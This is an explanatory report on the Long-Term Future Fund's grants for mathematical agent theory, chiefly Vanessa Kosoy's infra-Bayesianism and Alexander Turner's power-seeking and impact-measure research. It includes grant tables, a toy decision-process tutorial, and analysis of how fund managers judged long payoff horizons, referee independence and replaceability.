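# Long-Term Future Fund grants for infra-Bayesianism, power-seeking theorems and related mathematical agent theory

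## What is the Long-Term Future Fund, and what is mathematical agent theory?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is a charitable fund that makes small grants, many of them to individuals, to reduce the risk of global catastrophe, chiefly from artificial intelligence (AI). It belongs to EA Funds, a family of donor funds within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time. From 2019 onwards, the fund paid a few people to prove theorems about idealised decision-makers, work known as agent theory or agent foundations. The main recipients were Vanessa Kosoy, whose research programme produced infra-Bayesianism, a theory of belief and decision, and Alexander Turner, who proved theorems about when optimal behaviour involves seeking power. Research like theirs has little immediate use to anyone building an AI system, and any safety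 benefit will probably come long after the grants have been spent.

### The fund's money and size

The fund started in 2017. Few others made grants in AI safety at the time, according to Caleb Parikh's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). The fund's official purpose was wider than AI, and in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (2023) the managers also named pandemics and the promotion of longtermism, the view that the welfare of distant generations should weigh heavily in people's decisions now.

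Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, had supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money by the summer of 2023, according to Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023). The fund's income could be uneven. During the spring 2019 round, the managers received an unexpected gift of about $715,000 and reopened applications for another two weeks, according to their *Long-Term Future Fund: April 2019 grant recommendations* (2019). The gift was larger than the amount the fund gave away in an average round that year, about $450,000. Open Philanthropy and the fund also shared staff, and both set out to reduce this overlap in 2023, according to *EA Funds organisational update* (2023).

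The best account of the fund's growth is Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), which she wrote as its outgoing chair. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. The average grant barely changed, from roughly $38,000 to $34,600, so the growth came from making more grants. The share of applicants funded rose from 16% to about 30%. Bergal attributes much of the increase in applications to replacing three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications, a change she pushed through as chair.

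### How the managers chose

Each application went to one fund manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and gave it a score between −5 and +5. Other managers could add scores. The fund made the grant if the average score met a threshold, which had historically been between 2.0 and 2.5 but was 2.9 in August 2023, when money was short. Zhang and Parikh describe the score as a judgement about whether an application meets the funding threshold. It did not track expected benefit per dollar, and managers took little care over the exact score of an application that was plainly good or bad.

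To show donors what further donations would fund, Zhang and Parikh blended real applications into fictitious ones and ranked them by how large the fund's budget would have to be to support each one. A $120,000 stipend for a machine learning PhD to try a new approach to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, would be funded at a six-month budget of $1 million. An $85,000 grant for a computer science PhD graduate to move into agent foundations would be funded only at $7.5 million, which put it below the fund's bar that summer. This difference is weak evidence about the two fields, since the second applicant, in the example, had little to show for an earlier grant.

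Most managers worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week beside another job. Parikh defends this arrangement on the grounds that people who spend their days doing research or running organisations develop judgement that full-time grantmakers lack. A former manager, replying to Bergal, says that with so little time, managers relied on personal networks and other people's impressions of applicants, which made known applicants much more likely to get money. The fund nevertheless said it was willing to back odd ideas on a manager's inside view, meaning the manager's own judgement of a research direction rather than referees' opinions or a track record. These two practices conflict when the work is dense mathematics, because few managers could check it in the hours they had.

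Another rule of thumb favoured unusual research. When one manager was very excited about an application and the others were neutral, the fund leaned towards funding it, on the theory that following one person's strong enthusiasm leads to more big successes than following consensus. In their report on the grants of May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) cite a $99,330 grant for websites and other digital infrastructure. The principal investigator strongly supported it and two other managers doubted that it met the bar, but it passed on a vote.

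The fund was also unusually open about its reasons at first. EA Funds' *November 2020* (2020) covers ten grants from a regular round and one made outside it, totaling $505,000 and ranging from $3,579 to $150,000. Individual managers wrote up the grants in the first person, including their doubts and the references they had taken, and showed the text to the grantee before publication. Bergal later stopped requiring such reports because the managers could not keep up with applications, and the fund moved to a database of short entries. She also let grantees opt out of publicity; 11% of the money recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to grants without a public record. Bergal thought making more good grants was worth publishing less of the reasoning behind them. As a result, there is much better evidence of what managers were thinking from 2019 to 2021 than in the two years after,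 though longer write-ups of selected grants resumed in 2023.

### The fund in 2026

In August 2026 the managers announced that they would close the fund. Lowe Lundin (2026) reports in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* that it made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, totalling just under $35 million. Parikh writes that by then other funders had set up large programmes in the same areas, and that he and his colleagues had other work they thought more valuable. There was also friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds, because some of the grants he was keenest on, including grants to individuals, were legally complex or risked the charity's reputation.

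About $2.8 million of the remaining balance is to go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to Lundin's new fund as a seed grant. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) puts the last grant round in late 2026. Parikh did not want to give the old name to a new team because he thinks the fund's track record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people. That also reasonably describes the agent theory grants, which a handful of managers decided on.

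### Why study agents in the abstract?

In this field, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. The people who study agents mathematically worry most about AI systems that do not exist yet. Nobody can run experiments on these systems, and their inner workings may look nothing like those of current ones. But any system that pursues goals well in an unfamiliar world must presumably form expectations, revise them and choose actions based on them. A theorem that assumes only this would hold for any such system, however it is built. Similarly, Carnot's theorem in physics limits the efficiency of every heat engine, including engines that no one has designed.

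Kosoy's project is an ambitious version of the idea. EA Funds describes it as a mathematical theory of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and of alignment, meaning how to make AGI pursue what people intend. The fund also supported a sceptic, Richard Ngo, with the grant it made outside the regular round, which offered up to $150,000 for his doctorate. Ngo wrote in his application that people, including him, had criticised early arguments about dangerous AI for using formalisms such as utility maximisation where they do not apply. He expected concepts closer to cognitive science and evolution to be less precise but perhaps more useful for predicting how AGI would behave. The disagreement is about how closely a real system would resemble the idealised one, because engineers may learn nothing from a correct theorem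 if the resemblance is poor.

The fund also paid for work by other alignment researchers, who begin with neural networks. These are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values, which training adjusts by trial and correction. Zhang and colleagues describe a $1,500 grant to Joshua Clymer for computing time to test whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also do so on hard ones. They did not, because the reward models, which are networks that score answers, favoured personas resembling internet text over answers that followed the instruction. Another $40,000 helped Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid turn research on activation addition into an academic paper. In that technique, a researcher steers a network's output by adding a chosen vector to its internal state while it runs.

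Experiments like these give an answer about an existing system within months, but the answer may not hold for the next generation of models. Researchers can also disagree about how valuable the work was, even when results come quickly. Zhang counted work on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal state into parts that people can more easily interpret, among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior safety researcher who read a draft objected that the independent work, some of which the fund had paid for, was far less valuable than a parallel study by the AI company Anthropic.

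### A robot in a corridor

The mathematics in Kosoy's and Turner's work builds on a few standard concepts, which a toy example can introduce. A corridor has five squares in a row. The two end squares are exits, and the three between them are numbered 1, 2 and 3 from the left. A robot stands in one of the numbered squares and can move one square left or right at a time.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models such a task as states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The states are the robot's possible positions, and the actions are "left" and "right". The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. On a dry floor, "left" always moves the robot one square left, but on a wet floor it might do so with probability 0.9 and otherwise leave the robot where it was. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only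 on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The *reward* is a number the designer chooses for each outcome, such as 6 for leaving by the left exit, 10 for leaving by the right, and 0 for any other step.

*Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. It multiplies a reward that arrives after k steps by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the floor is dry and the robot starts in square 1, one step from the left exit and three from the right. At γ = 0.9, the left exit is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and the right exit is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the right exit is better. At γ = 0.5, the values are 3 and 1.25, so the left exit is better. The two exits are worth the same when 10γ² = 6, which gives a γ of about 0.77.

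A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and an *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected discounted reward from every state. The optimal policy is "right" everywhere at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.5 it is "left" in square 1 and "right" in squares 2 and 3. The approach is attractive because neither result depends on what the robot is made of. Turner asked which actions are optimal for most of the possible rewards when the layout stays fixed.

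So far the robot's designer knew the layout. Suppose now that only one exit is open, the same one every day, and that nothing in the program fixes which. The program holds two hypotheses, "left open" and "right open", with probability 0.5 each. A draught sensor points to the open exit 80% of the time. *Bayesian updating* multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the observation, then rescales so that the total is 1:

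P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / Σ P(e | h′) P(h′)

where the sum runs over all hypotheses h′. After one reading that points right, "right open" has probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. After a second such reading it has about 0.94.

*Regret* measures what ignorance costs. Take the sensor away, start the robot in square 2 each morning, allow it one exit a day, and let it earn 1 if that exit is open and 0 if it is shut. An agent that knew the right hypothesis from the start would earn N in N days, so under hypothesis h

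Regret(N, h) = N − E[total reward in N days | h].

A robot that tries the left exit on the first day and remembers the result has a regret of 0 if the left exit is open and 1 if it is not, however long the experiment runs. A robot that goes left every day has a regret of N after N days if the right exit is the open one. Learning theorists look for policies like the first robot's, where the average regret per day shrinks towards zero under every hypothesis on the list.

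Such guarantees can fail in at least two ways. First, a mistake may be irreversible. If there is a lift shaft behind the wrong exit and the robot's first mistake destroys it, no policy does well under both hypotheses, and even a coin toss leaves an expected regret of N/2. Second, the true environment may not be among the hypotheses. This is called *nonrealizability*. For example, a caretaker might shut, every night, whichever exit the robot used that day. If the robot leaves by the left exit on Monday, that rules out "right open", and finding the left exit shut on Tuesday rules out "left open". Both hypotheses then have probability zero, and the updating formula divides zero by zero. Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to obtain guarantees despite nonrealizability.

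### The payoff horizon

The payoff horizon of a piece of research is the time between paying for it and its first practical use in making an AI system safer. The end of this period is easily confused with the end of the grant or the date of the research result. Suppose a mathematician receives a one-year stipend in January 2021. The grant ends in December, but she may prove the theorem she hoped for in March, or three years later on another funder's money. The payoff horizon ends only when somebody uses the theorem to build or change an AI system and the system is safer as a result, which may take decades or never happen. The same is true of experimental work. Clymer's benchmark came out quickly, but its payoff horizon ends only when somebody uses it to make an AI system safer.

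The fund spent its money on a much shorter timescale than this. Zhang and Parikh say that it evened out its spending over months but generally did not save from one year to the next, whereas Open Philanthropy planned over decades. A one-year stipend for agent theory would therefore usually run out, and the researcher would reapply, before any practical use could show whether the first grant had been wise. The managers had to rely on such things as references, publications or their own sense of the work.

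The fund also paid to study how well anyone can predict over such spans, which is an open question. EA Funds reports a grant of up to $55,000 to David Bernard, a doctoral student in economics, to test how forecasts of an action's effects lose accuracy as the span grows from one year to twenty. In his application, Bernard cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which accuracy fell quickly over three to five years. Tetlock's forecasters were predicting what the world would look like, but a grantmaker has to predict what difference a grant will make, and for agent theory the span may well be longer than five years.

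## Which grants went to this work, and how large were they?

Between April 2019 and April 2023, the fund made seven public grants, worth $325,900, for Vanessa Kosoy's and Alexander Turner's lines of research. Kosoy received $200,000, Turner received $121,500, and Viktoria Malyasova received the remaining $4,400 to learn infra-Bayesianism. The purposes and amounts come from the fund's payout reports. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the longest period, from January 2022 to April 2023, and also lists Turner's earlier grants. *May 2021* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2021) also lists his 2021 grant.

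| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Alexander Turner | $30,000 | Doctoral thesis on mild optimisation and corrigibility | *Long-Term Future Fund*, April 2019 |
| 2020 | Alexander Turner | $30,000 | When and why AI designs would seek power | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| November 2020 | Vanessa Kosoy | $100,000 | A mathematical theory of AGI and its alignment | EA Funds |
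| April 2021 | Alexander Turner | $30,000 | Formalising the problem of avoiding side effects | Long-Term Future Fund, May 2021 |
| 2022 | Alexander Turner | $31,500 | Twelve-month supplement to a research fellowship | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| July 2022 | Viktoria Malyasova | $4,400 | Learning infra-Bayesianism before a training programme | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| April 2023 | Vanessa Kosoy | $100,000 | Half of a two-year stipend for her learning-theoretic agenda | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |

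Turner was a third-year doctoral student in computer science when he applied in 2019. A teaching assistantship paid for his studies, and he asked for one or more trimesters of funding to spend more time on alignment. The summer before, he had designed an impact measure, a penalty meant to stop an agent from causing large side effects. With a good impact measure, a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible would make only a few thousand. He wanted his thesis to go on to cover mild optimisation (pursuing a goal without pushing it to extremes) and corrigibility (letting people correct the agent or switch it off).

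Only the 2020 grant has power-seeking in its stated purpose. The 2021 grant was again for work on side effects. The 2022 grant topped up a fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Its inclusion is the most doubtful of the seven because the grant description names no research subject. Without it, the total would be $294,400.

Kosoy's two grants paid for her whole agenda, of which infra-Bayesianism is one part. The 2023 grant covered half of her stipend for two years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that has long worked on agent foundations, paid the other half. Together they paid her about $100,000 a year. Of the seven grant descriptions, only Malyasova's mentions infra-Bayesianism. She was preparing for SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors.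 The fund's public spending on infra-Bayesianism itself was therefore between $4,400 and $204,400, and its spending on the power-seeking theorems was between $30,000 and $121,500.

### How the managers set the amounts

The size of a grant depended largely on what the recipient would otherwise earn, so a larger grant did not necessarily mean that the managers thought more highly of the research. Oliver Habryka, the manager who evaluated the 2023 grants to Kosoy and Turner, started from industry pay minus 30%. He wanted a stipend low enough to deter people who only wanted easy money, but high enough that good researchers would not all leave for industry. He also thought self-employed people needed 20–40% more than employees, to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. The manager adjusted the applicant's budget, and then the fund's chair and the director of EA Funds reviewed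 the amount.

This helps to explain why Turner's grants grew so much. The $30,000 in 2019 supplemented his income as a student, whereas in April 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for a year of full-time work. The April grant was for shard theory, which concerns how rewards in training shape a system's values, and for interpretability research on networks trained by reward. A month earlier, the fund had approved $115,411, including travel and office space, for a team of five led by Turner to work on steering vectors, the vectors used in activation addition.

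Both grants funded research on trained networks, so they do not belong with his grants for agent theory. They total $335,411, about $9,500 more than the seven grants in the table combined. The $220,000 grant was still unpaid when Bergal and colleagues published their report.

### Other grants for agent theory

A grant counts as agent theory only if its stated purpose is to do, learn or assist mathematical work on what a goal-directed decision-maker would believe and do, whatever that decision-maker is built from. The recipient's reputation or later work cannot qualify it. Gergely Szucs's $70,000 grant in June 2022 does not count because he proposed an overview of alignment research in general.

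Three grants of $30,000 each from April 2019 are harder to classify. Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended them, called all three deconfusion research, which aims to clarify concepts and expose mistaken assumptions rather than produce a usable technique. Anand Srinivasan wanted to prove what particular AI systems can and cannot represent, given their architecture and training. AlphaGo, for example, can represent patterns on a Go board but nothing as complicated as a plan to take over. This work is mathematical, but it fails the test because it depends on how the system is built. Nikhil Kunapuli looked to biology for ideas about safe exploration, asking why most mutations destroy neither the organism nor its ecosystem. His project also fails, because he was not proposing mathematics about decision-makers. David Girardo's project is the hardest to classify. He drew on category theory and neuroscience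 to study how abstractions build on one another, hoping to connect the internal and external views of what he called value synthesis. That purpose is too vague to show whether the project qualifies, and counting it would add $30,000 to the figures below.

Excluding these, the fund made at least fifteen other public grants for agent theory, worth about $557,000. The largest recipient was John Wentworth, an independent researcher who studies natural abstraction, the idea that very different minds would summarise the world using the same concepts. He received $180,000 for a year's research, more than Turner's four agent theory grants combined. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (*December 2021*) recommended another $50,000 for Wentworth to a private funder, because they believed that such open-ended research might include work a charity could not pay for.

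Two of the recipients worked on the same project. David Reber joined Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, to extend a cautious learning agent that Cohen had designed with Marcus Hutter. Reber later stopped, and Cohen continued with James Bernardi (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021). The project was partly experimental, so it is a less clear case than Wentworth's. The table leaves out a separate $20,000 grant that Reber received in late 2021, because it was for reading about AI safety and finding mentors during his doctorate.

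| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | John Wentworth | $35,000 | Tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis | Long-Term Future Fund, May 2021 |
| April 2021 | Adam Shimi | $60,000 | A year's independent research, including a formal account of goal-directedness | Long-Term Future Fund, May 2021 |
| April 2021 | David Reber | $3,273 | Extending Cohen and Hutter's cautious agent | Long-Term Future Fund, May 2021 |
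| July 2021 | James Bernardi | $28,320 | Eight months on the same project | Bergal and colleagues, July 2021 |
| Late 2021 | Adam Shimi | $17,355 | Top-up to his earlier grant | Bergal and colleagues, December 2021 |
| Late 2021 | Aysajan Eziz | $45,000 | Nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth | Bergal and colleagues, December 2021 |
| August 2022 | Steve Petersen | $20,815 | Foundations of agency for AI safety | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
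| September 2022 | John Wentworth | $180,000 | A year's research on applying natural abstraction | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| October 2022 | Daniel Herrmann | $64,000 | Time off teaching for a doctorate on agents that are part of the world they reason about | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| November 2022 | Johannes C. Mayer | $24,000 | Making ideas such as goals and wanting apply to computational systems | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
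| February 2023 | Alex Altair | $8,000 | A framework for optimisation | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| February 2023 | Tamsin Leake | $30,000 | Six months on formal alignment and agent foundations | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| March 2023 | Matt MacDermott | $24,000 | Three months on agent foundations after SERI MATS | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
| April 2023 | Iván Godoy | $6,000 | Study, mainly of agent foundations, and a local research group | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |
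| April 2023 | Alfred Harwood | $11,000 | Geometric rationality and ergodicity economics, applied to decision theory and AI | Bergal and colleagues, April 2023 |

### Share of the fund's spending

The fund was still small when it made Kosoy's first grant, which was 28% of the money in the regular round of November 2020. The next largest grant in that round was at most $55,000. The fund gave her the same amount again in April 2023, which was less than 1% of the $12.16 million it had paid out since January 2022.

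The grants to Kosoy, Turner and Malyasova in those sixteen months total $135,900, or 1.1% of the money the fund paid out. The other agent theory grants of the same period total $368,000 and bring the share to about 4%. By comparison, the fund gave SERI MATS $316,000 in June 2022, nearly as much as all seven grants to Kosoy, Turner and Malyasova over four years.

### What is missing from these totals

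Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees who opted out of a public report received $1.41 million. That is more than four times the total for Kosoy, Turner and Malyasova, so even a few unreported grants for agent theory could raise the share noticeably. Other grantees stayed anonymous but allowed the fund to describe their grants. One received $14,019 in April 2023 for research and articles on large language models, agent foundations and alignment, but people outside the fund can't tell how much of that went to agent foundations.

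The fund also referred some applications to other funders. By November 2020, EA Funds was offering this to applicants who did not want a public report. In the second half of 2021, the fund referred two grants totalling $110,000 to private funders, including Wentworth's $50,000 grant. It referred two others totalling $120,000 in the months before April 2021, and two more totalling $501,000 between January 2022 and April 2023. The totals leave out any agent theory grants among those four. They also leave out unrestricted gifts to organisations, such as the $50,000 that MIRI received in April 2019, because MIRI could spend the money on any of its work.

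The dates are less reliable than the amounts. Habryka dates Turner's $31,500 supplement to 2022, but Bergal and colleagues do not include it in their list of public grants decided from January 2022 onwards. The managers may have approved it in late 2021, which would lower the three researchers' share of the $12.16 million from 1.1% to 0.9%. Habryka also omits the 2019 grant from his list of Turner's earlier funding, so the list understates that funding by $30,000.

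The amounts are occasionally inconsistent too. Bergal and colleagues list the grant for Solomon Sia's work on the regulation of prediction markets as $71,000 in the write-up and $138,000 in the table of grants. Kosoy's 2023 grant and Turner's 2021 grant are each listed with the same amount in two places.

The fund paid for only part of this research. MIRI, Turner's university and his Berkeley fellowship also contributed. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that tries to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, funded Paul Rapoport's independent research on infra-Bayesianism, which he wrote up as "Infra-bayesian Agents Play Population Games for Fabulous Prizes".

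## What did the fund managers expect, and by when?

Oliver Habryka wrote all six of the fund's write-ups on Kosoy and Turner between 2019 and 2023, and none of them gives a year by which the mathematics should make an AI system safer. The only dates in them are for past grants, past work and the start of a university term. His reasons for the grants were mostly about the researchers' abilities, other people's opinions of them, and how their work might change the way people think about alignment. Readers have to infer when he expected the work to help, using these reasons and what the managers said elsewhere about forecasts and powerful AI.

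### Why no dates?

Habryka gave numbers on other subjects. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* report, he put at least a 5% chance on the alignment field's growth being harmful at that time, and about a 20% chance on changing his mind about future grants to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Adam Gleave, a fund manager who was also a doctoral student at that centre, wrote in the May 2021 report that one anonymous student had about a 25% chance of not turning to more relevant research within three years, in which case Gleave would regret the grant. The same report quotes applicants at Cambridge who expected their project on the lessons of COVID-19 to take ten years or more.

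The fund did not routinely predict what its grants would achieve. Asked about this in the managers' public question session of December 2020, *Long-Term Future Fund*, Habryka said they had not done it. He had tried forecasting in his work on LessWrong, an online forum, where a useful set of forecasts took him five to ten hours and it was slow to get five people who readily disagree to settle on exactly what they were forecasting. Forecasting could take up a part-time manager's whole week of work for the fund. The managers had sometimes noted informally what would convince them that a grant had been a good idea, and one of them hoped to try quick forecasts for about half the grants.

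The score from −5 to +5 doesn't show when a manager expected a grant to pay off, though another reply suggested that it already provided much of the value of a forecast. A score of +4 could mean a modest benefit next year or a large one in 2045, and it doesn't commit the manager to any event that anyone can later check.

Habryka also had a general reason to be wary of predicting when Kosoy's work would pay off. In the November 2020 EA Funds report, where he made his case for Kosoy, he wrote that Tetlock's research left it very unclear what to make of forecasts more than five years ahead. The other evidence he mentioned was Stuart Armstrong's check, ten and then twenty years later, of predictions the futurist Ray Kurzweil had made in 1999.

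### The case for Kosoy in 2020

Habryka said he did not fully understand Kosoy's agenda. He relied mainly on strongly positive references from researchers at MIRI and at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and from a few independent researchers. Not all of them thought her agenda was the most promising direction in alignment, but almost all agreed that it was worth pursuing and that she should be funded to pursue it.

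He had benefited from Kosoy's work on quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best one, and on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. He also admired her comments on other people's research. These experiences are better evidence that she was a good researcher than that her main agenda would lead to safe AI.

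Even so, EA Funds records that he was more excited about this grant than any other in the round. He had found very few alignment researchers who excited him, because most people made little headway on the problems. He called Kosoy's research a "trailhead" that could open more avenues, and thought it addressed the core of the technical problem. The term suggests a fairly long wait, of unspecified length, because someone must pursue one of those avenues before there is anything to apply.

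His enthusiasm also fits his doubts about safety research that stays very close to mainstream machine learning, which the Long-Term Future Fund published in its September 2020 report. Several authors had told him they had to cut their most important contributions to alignment to get through peer review. Some papers also gained simulations with predictable results, which distracted from the general argument. An independent mathematician who published on a specialist forum was largely free of these pressures. He noted that most other managers did not share his scepticism.

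Habryka was thus more enthusiastic about an agenda he did not fully understand than about Turner's impact measures, which he understood well enough to doubt. This is a little worrying, because weak steps are harder to find in dense mathematics, and a manager may miss flaws that they would object to in a clearer proposal. But Habryka was open about the limits of his understanding, so readers can at least discount his enthusiasm.

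### Were the referees independent?

As referees, MIRI's researchers were well placed to judge Kosoy's competence. They were less independent judges of whether this kind of research was useful, since MIRI had spent years on agent foundations and its staff presumably thought the work worthwhile.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that agent theory will help make AI safe. Because specialists joined the field believing it will help, each would call a competent agenda worth pursuing with probability 0.9 if agent theory will help and 0.8 if it won't. By Bayes' rule, one such endorsement raises the manager's estimate to only 53%. Three raise it to 59% if the specialists formed their views independently, and to less if they learned them from one another. An outsider might instead endorse the agenda with probability 0.6 if agent theory will help and 0.2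 if it won't. That outsider's endorsement alone would raise the manager's estimate from 50% to 75%.

The actual referees were a more varied group than these specialists and may have included a sceptic, but the report does not name them. The fund did, however, rely on MIRI's judgment repeatedly. In the April 2019 report, *Long-Term Future Fund*, Alex Zhu said that MIRI researchers would assess the quality of all three of his deconfusion grants. One of those grantees had co-founded a company with Zhu and served as its chief technology officer. MIRI paid half of Kosoy's 2023 stipend, which is good evidence that its praise was sincere, but the payment does not count as a second opinion because it came from the same organization as the praise.

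In the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, Evan Hubinger, a guest manager who worked at MIRI, supported John Wentworth's grant partly because he, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski all thought highly of Wentworth's work. He added that MIRI researchers seemed a good reference class for judging agent foundations. They probably are good judges of whether the work is good agent foundations, but using their opinion as evidence that agent foundations will help anyone build a safe system is close to circular.

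The fund asked Rohin Shah, a safety researcher with no connection to it, to review its November 2020 grant to an anonymous student, according to EA Funds. It did this because donors could not judge a grantee whose name they did not know. Donors were hardly better able to judge mathematics that the responsible manager could not follow. In his application, Ngo named Shah among the critics of the early utility-maximisation arguments, and praise for Kosoy's agenda from someone with Shah's views would have carried more weight than praise from MIRI.

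Turner's referees disagreed with one another, so Habryka still had to judge which of them to defer to. He wrote in 2019 that a variety of researchers shared his view that impact measures were very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on the core problems, but that others he trusted were excited about them. Without the second group, he would probably not have recommended the grant, or would have recommended a smaller one, according to *Long-Term Future Fund*.

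### Deconfusion and its weak link

By 2023 Habryka was more specific about what Kosoy's work might do. He wrote in the report by Bergal and colleagues that she might expose confusions and mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works, and that resolving these would help people navigate the many possible approaches to alignment. He classed this as deconfusion research, and warned that he was deferring to others so heavily that he did not much trust his own predictions.

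For example, suppose an engineer plans a safety method for the robot in the corridor, assuming that a learner will eventually do well if it considers enough hypotheses. A mathematician then proves that this is not guaranteed when a caretaker reacts to the robot's choices in a way that no hypothesis covers. The engineer may drop the plan within months, even if the mathematician never finds a better guarantee. The theorem has then already been of some use, although the system becomes safer only once the engineer has found and used another method.

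Gleave made a similar case for funding Adam Shimi's attempt to formalise goal-directedness. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, he doubted that Shimi or anyone else would find a definition that everyone accepted, but he expected such attempts to reveal hidden assumptions and eventually to yield a more precise classification of the kinds of goal-directedness.

Other researchers do have to understand it, though. An engineer can use an algorithm without following the proof behind it, but researchers can't use a proof to correct their assumptions unless they follow it. Bergal and colleagues report that Habryka found Kosoy's work technically dense and had met nobody who could explain it to him in a relatively straightforward way. He had heard that her interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk was a better introduction, but it came out after he had evaluated the grant. More than two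 years after the first grant, his difficulty in understanding the work was a bad sign, and more so for deconfusion than if the fund had been paying for an algorithm.

Habryka had better evidence of this sort about Turner. By the January 2020 grant, he had spoken to several people who thought Turner's work had made a difference to their thinking about alignment. He also praised the effort Turner put into explaining his ideas, mainly in a series of posts called "Reframing Impact". He argued that researchers who explain their ideas badly create research debt, which wastes the time of everyone after them and confuses them.

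### Backing Turner's way of working

The case for Turner was unusual because the fund manager, Habryka, disagreed with the research. He worried that impact measures might draw attention away from better approaches and bring dubious philosophical assumptions into the field. In the April 2019 report, *Long-Term Future Fund*, he asked readers to see the grant as an endorsement of how Turner worked, not of impact measures. Turner had read and reviewed many mathematics textbooks and had asked early for public feedback about what to study. He had started on open problems long before covering all the recommended background, and had quickly made what Habryka considered novel contributions. Habryka wanted others to follow Turner's example.

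The second grant, nine months later, was for work on power-seeking, but the Long-Term Future Fund published no prediction of what theorems about power-seeking might achieve. The reasons Habryka gave in the fund's report were about impact measures and Turner's general quality as a researcher. He still had concerns about impact measures, but Turner's results had made him substantially more open to the approach, and he trusted Turner to deal with its philosophical difficulties.

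The third grant, in 2021, received little fresh scrutiny. In his write-up for the Long-Term Future Fund, Habryka reused long passages from his first two and said the case was very similar. He added that Turner had since helped other promising researchers get started, and that more people had found his work valuable.

These are reasons to invest in a person. Some of the benefit can come early, if others copy the researcher's habits, and the researcher can move to a better topic if the first one disappoints. Habryka applied much the same reasoning outside mathematical agent theory, to David Manheim's project on the structure of AI risk. He was not excited by Manheim's earlier project, but he trusted Manheim to know what was worth doing.

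Gleave's rule of thumb for supplementing students' incomes had a similar basis. He would be very excited to buy an extra hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time for $50, would weakly favour it at $100, and would lean against it at $200. A $30,000 grant would have to free 600 hours to meet the $50 price, or 300 hours to meet the $100 price. The calculation doesn't cover what the research will be good for, or when.

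### The replaceability argument

In the Long-Term Future Fund report in January 2020, Habryka gave a reason to support Turner's direction despite his doubts. He wrote that it is generally more valuable to pursue a promising approach that many people doubt than one already known to be good, because someone else is much more likely to pursue the known one anyway.

As a formula, the expected value of supporting a project is roughly

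p × V × (1 − r)

where p is the chance that the project succeeds, V is the value of success, and r is the chance that others would achieve the same thing without the grant. Suppose a popular project has p = 0.3 and r = 0.9, and a doubted one has p = 0.05 and r = 0.2. If success is worth the same in both cases, the popular project is worth 0.03V and the doubted one 0.04V. The doubted project wins although it is six times less likely to succeed. If its p falls to 0.03, it is worth only 0.024V and loses.

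The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on p. Habryka's wording assumes that the doubted approach is promising, and in this case he was one of the doubters. Scepticism from well-informed people is a reason to think r is low, but it is also some evidence that p is low. Turner's results, which were more interesting than Habryka had expected, seem to have tipped the balance for him.

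The formula's answer also depends on when the result would be useful, although the formula seems to let a manager skip that question. Without a grant, others would usually still find the result, only later. If somebody else would have proved Turner's theorems five years later, the grant made them available five years early. That matters a lot if an AI company has to choose between two designs during those years, and very little if nobody can use the theorems for thirty years.

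By 2023 Habryka had turned the idea into an argument about incentives. He wrote in the report by Bergal and colleagues that it is more important to reward someone whose work shows a funder was partly wrong about a research direction than someone whose work has predictable effects. This version needs no time horizon, because the surprise has already happened when the researcher reapplies. But a result can surprise a fund manager without ever making an AI system safer.

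### A sort of tenure

Writing for the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021, Hubinger gave a different reason. He thought researchers who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure", so that they feel free to pursue what excites them even if nobody else finds it exciting. He applied this to Wentworth, whose current project he also liked, and to Michael Cohen, David Reber's collaborator. He had mixed feelings about Reber's project but thought Cohen's record justified it. The word "tenure" doesn't appear in the write-ups on Turner or Kosoy, though Turner's third grant came close to tenure in practice.

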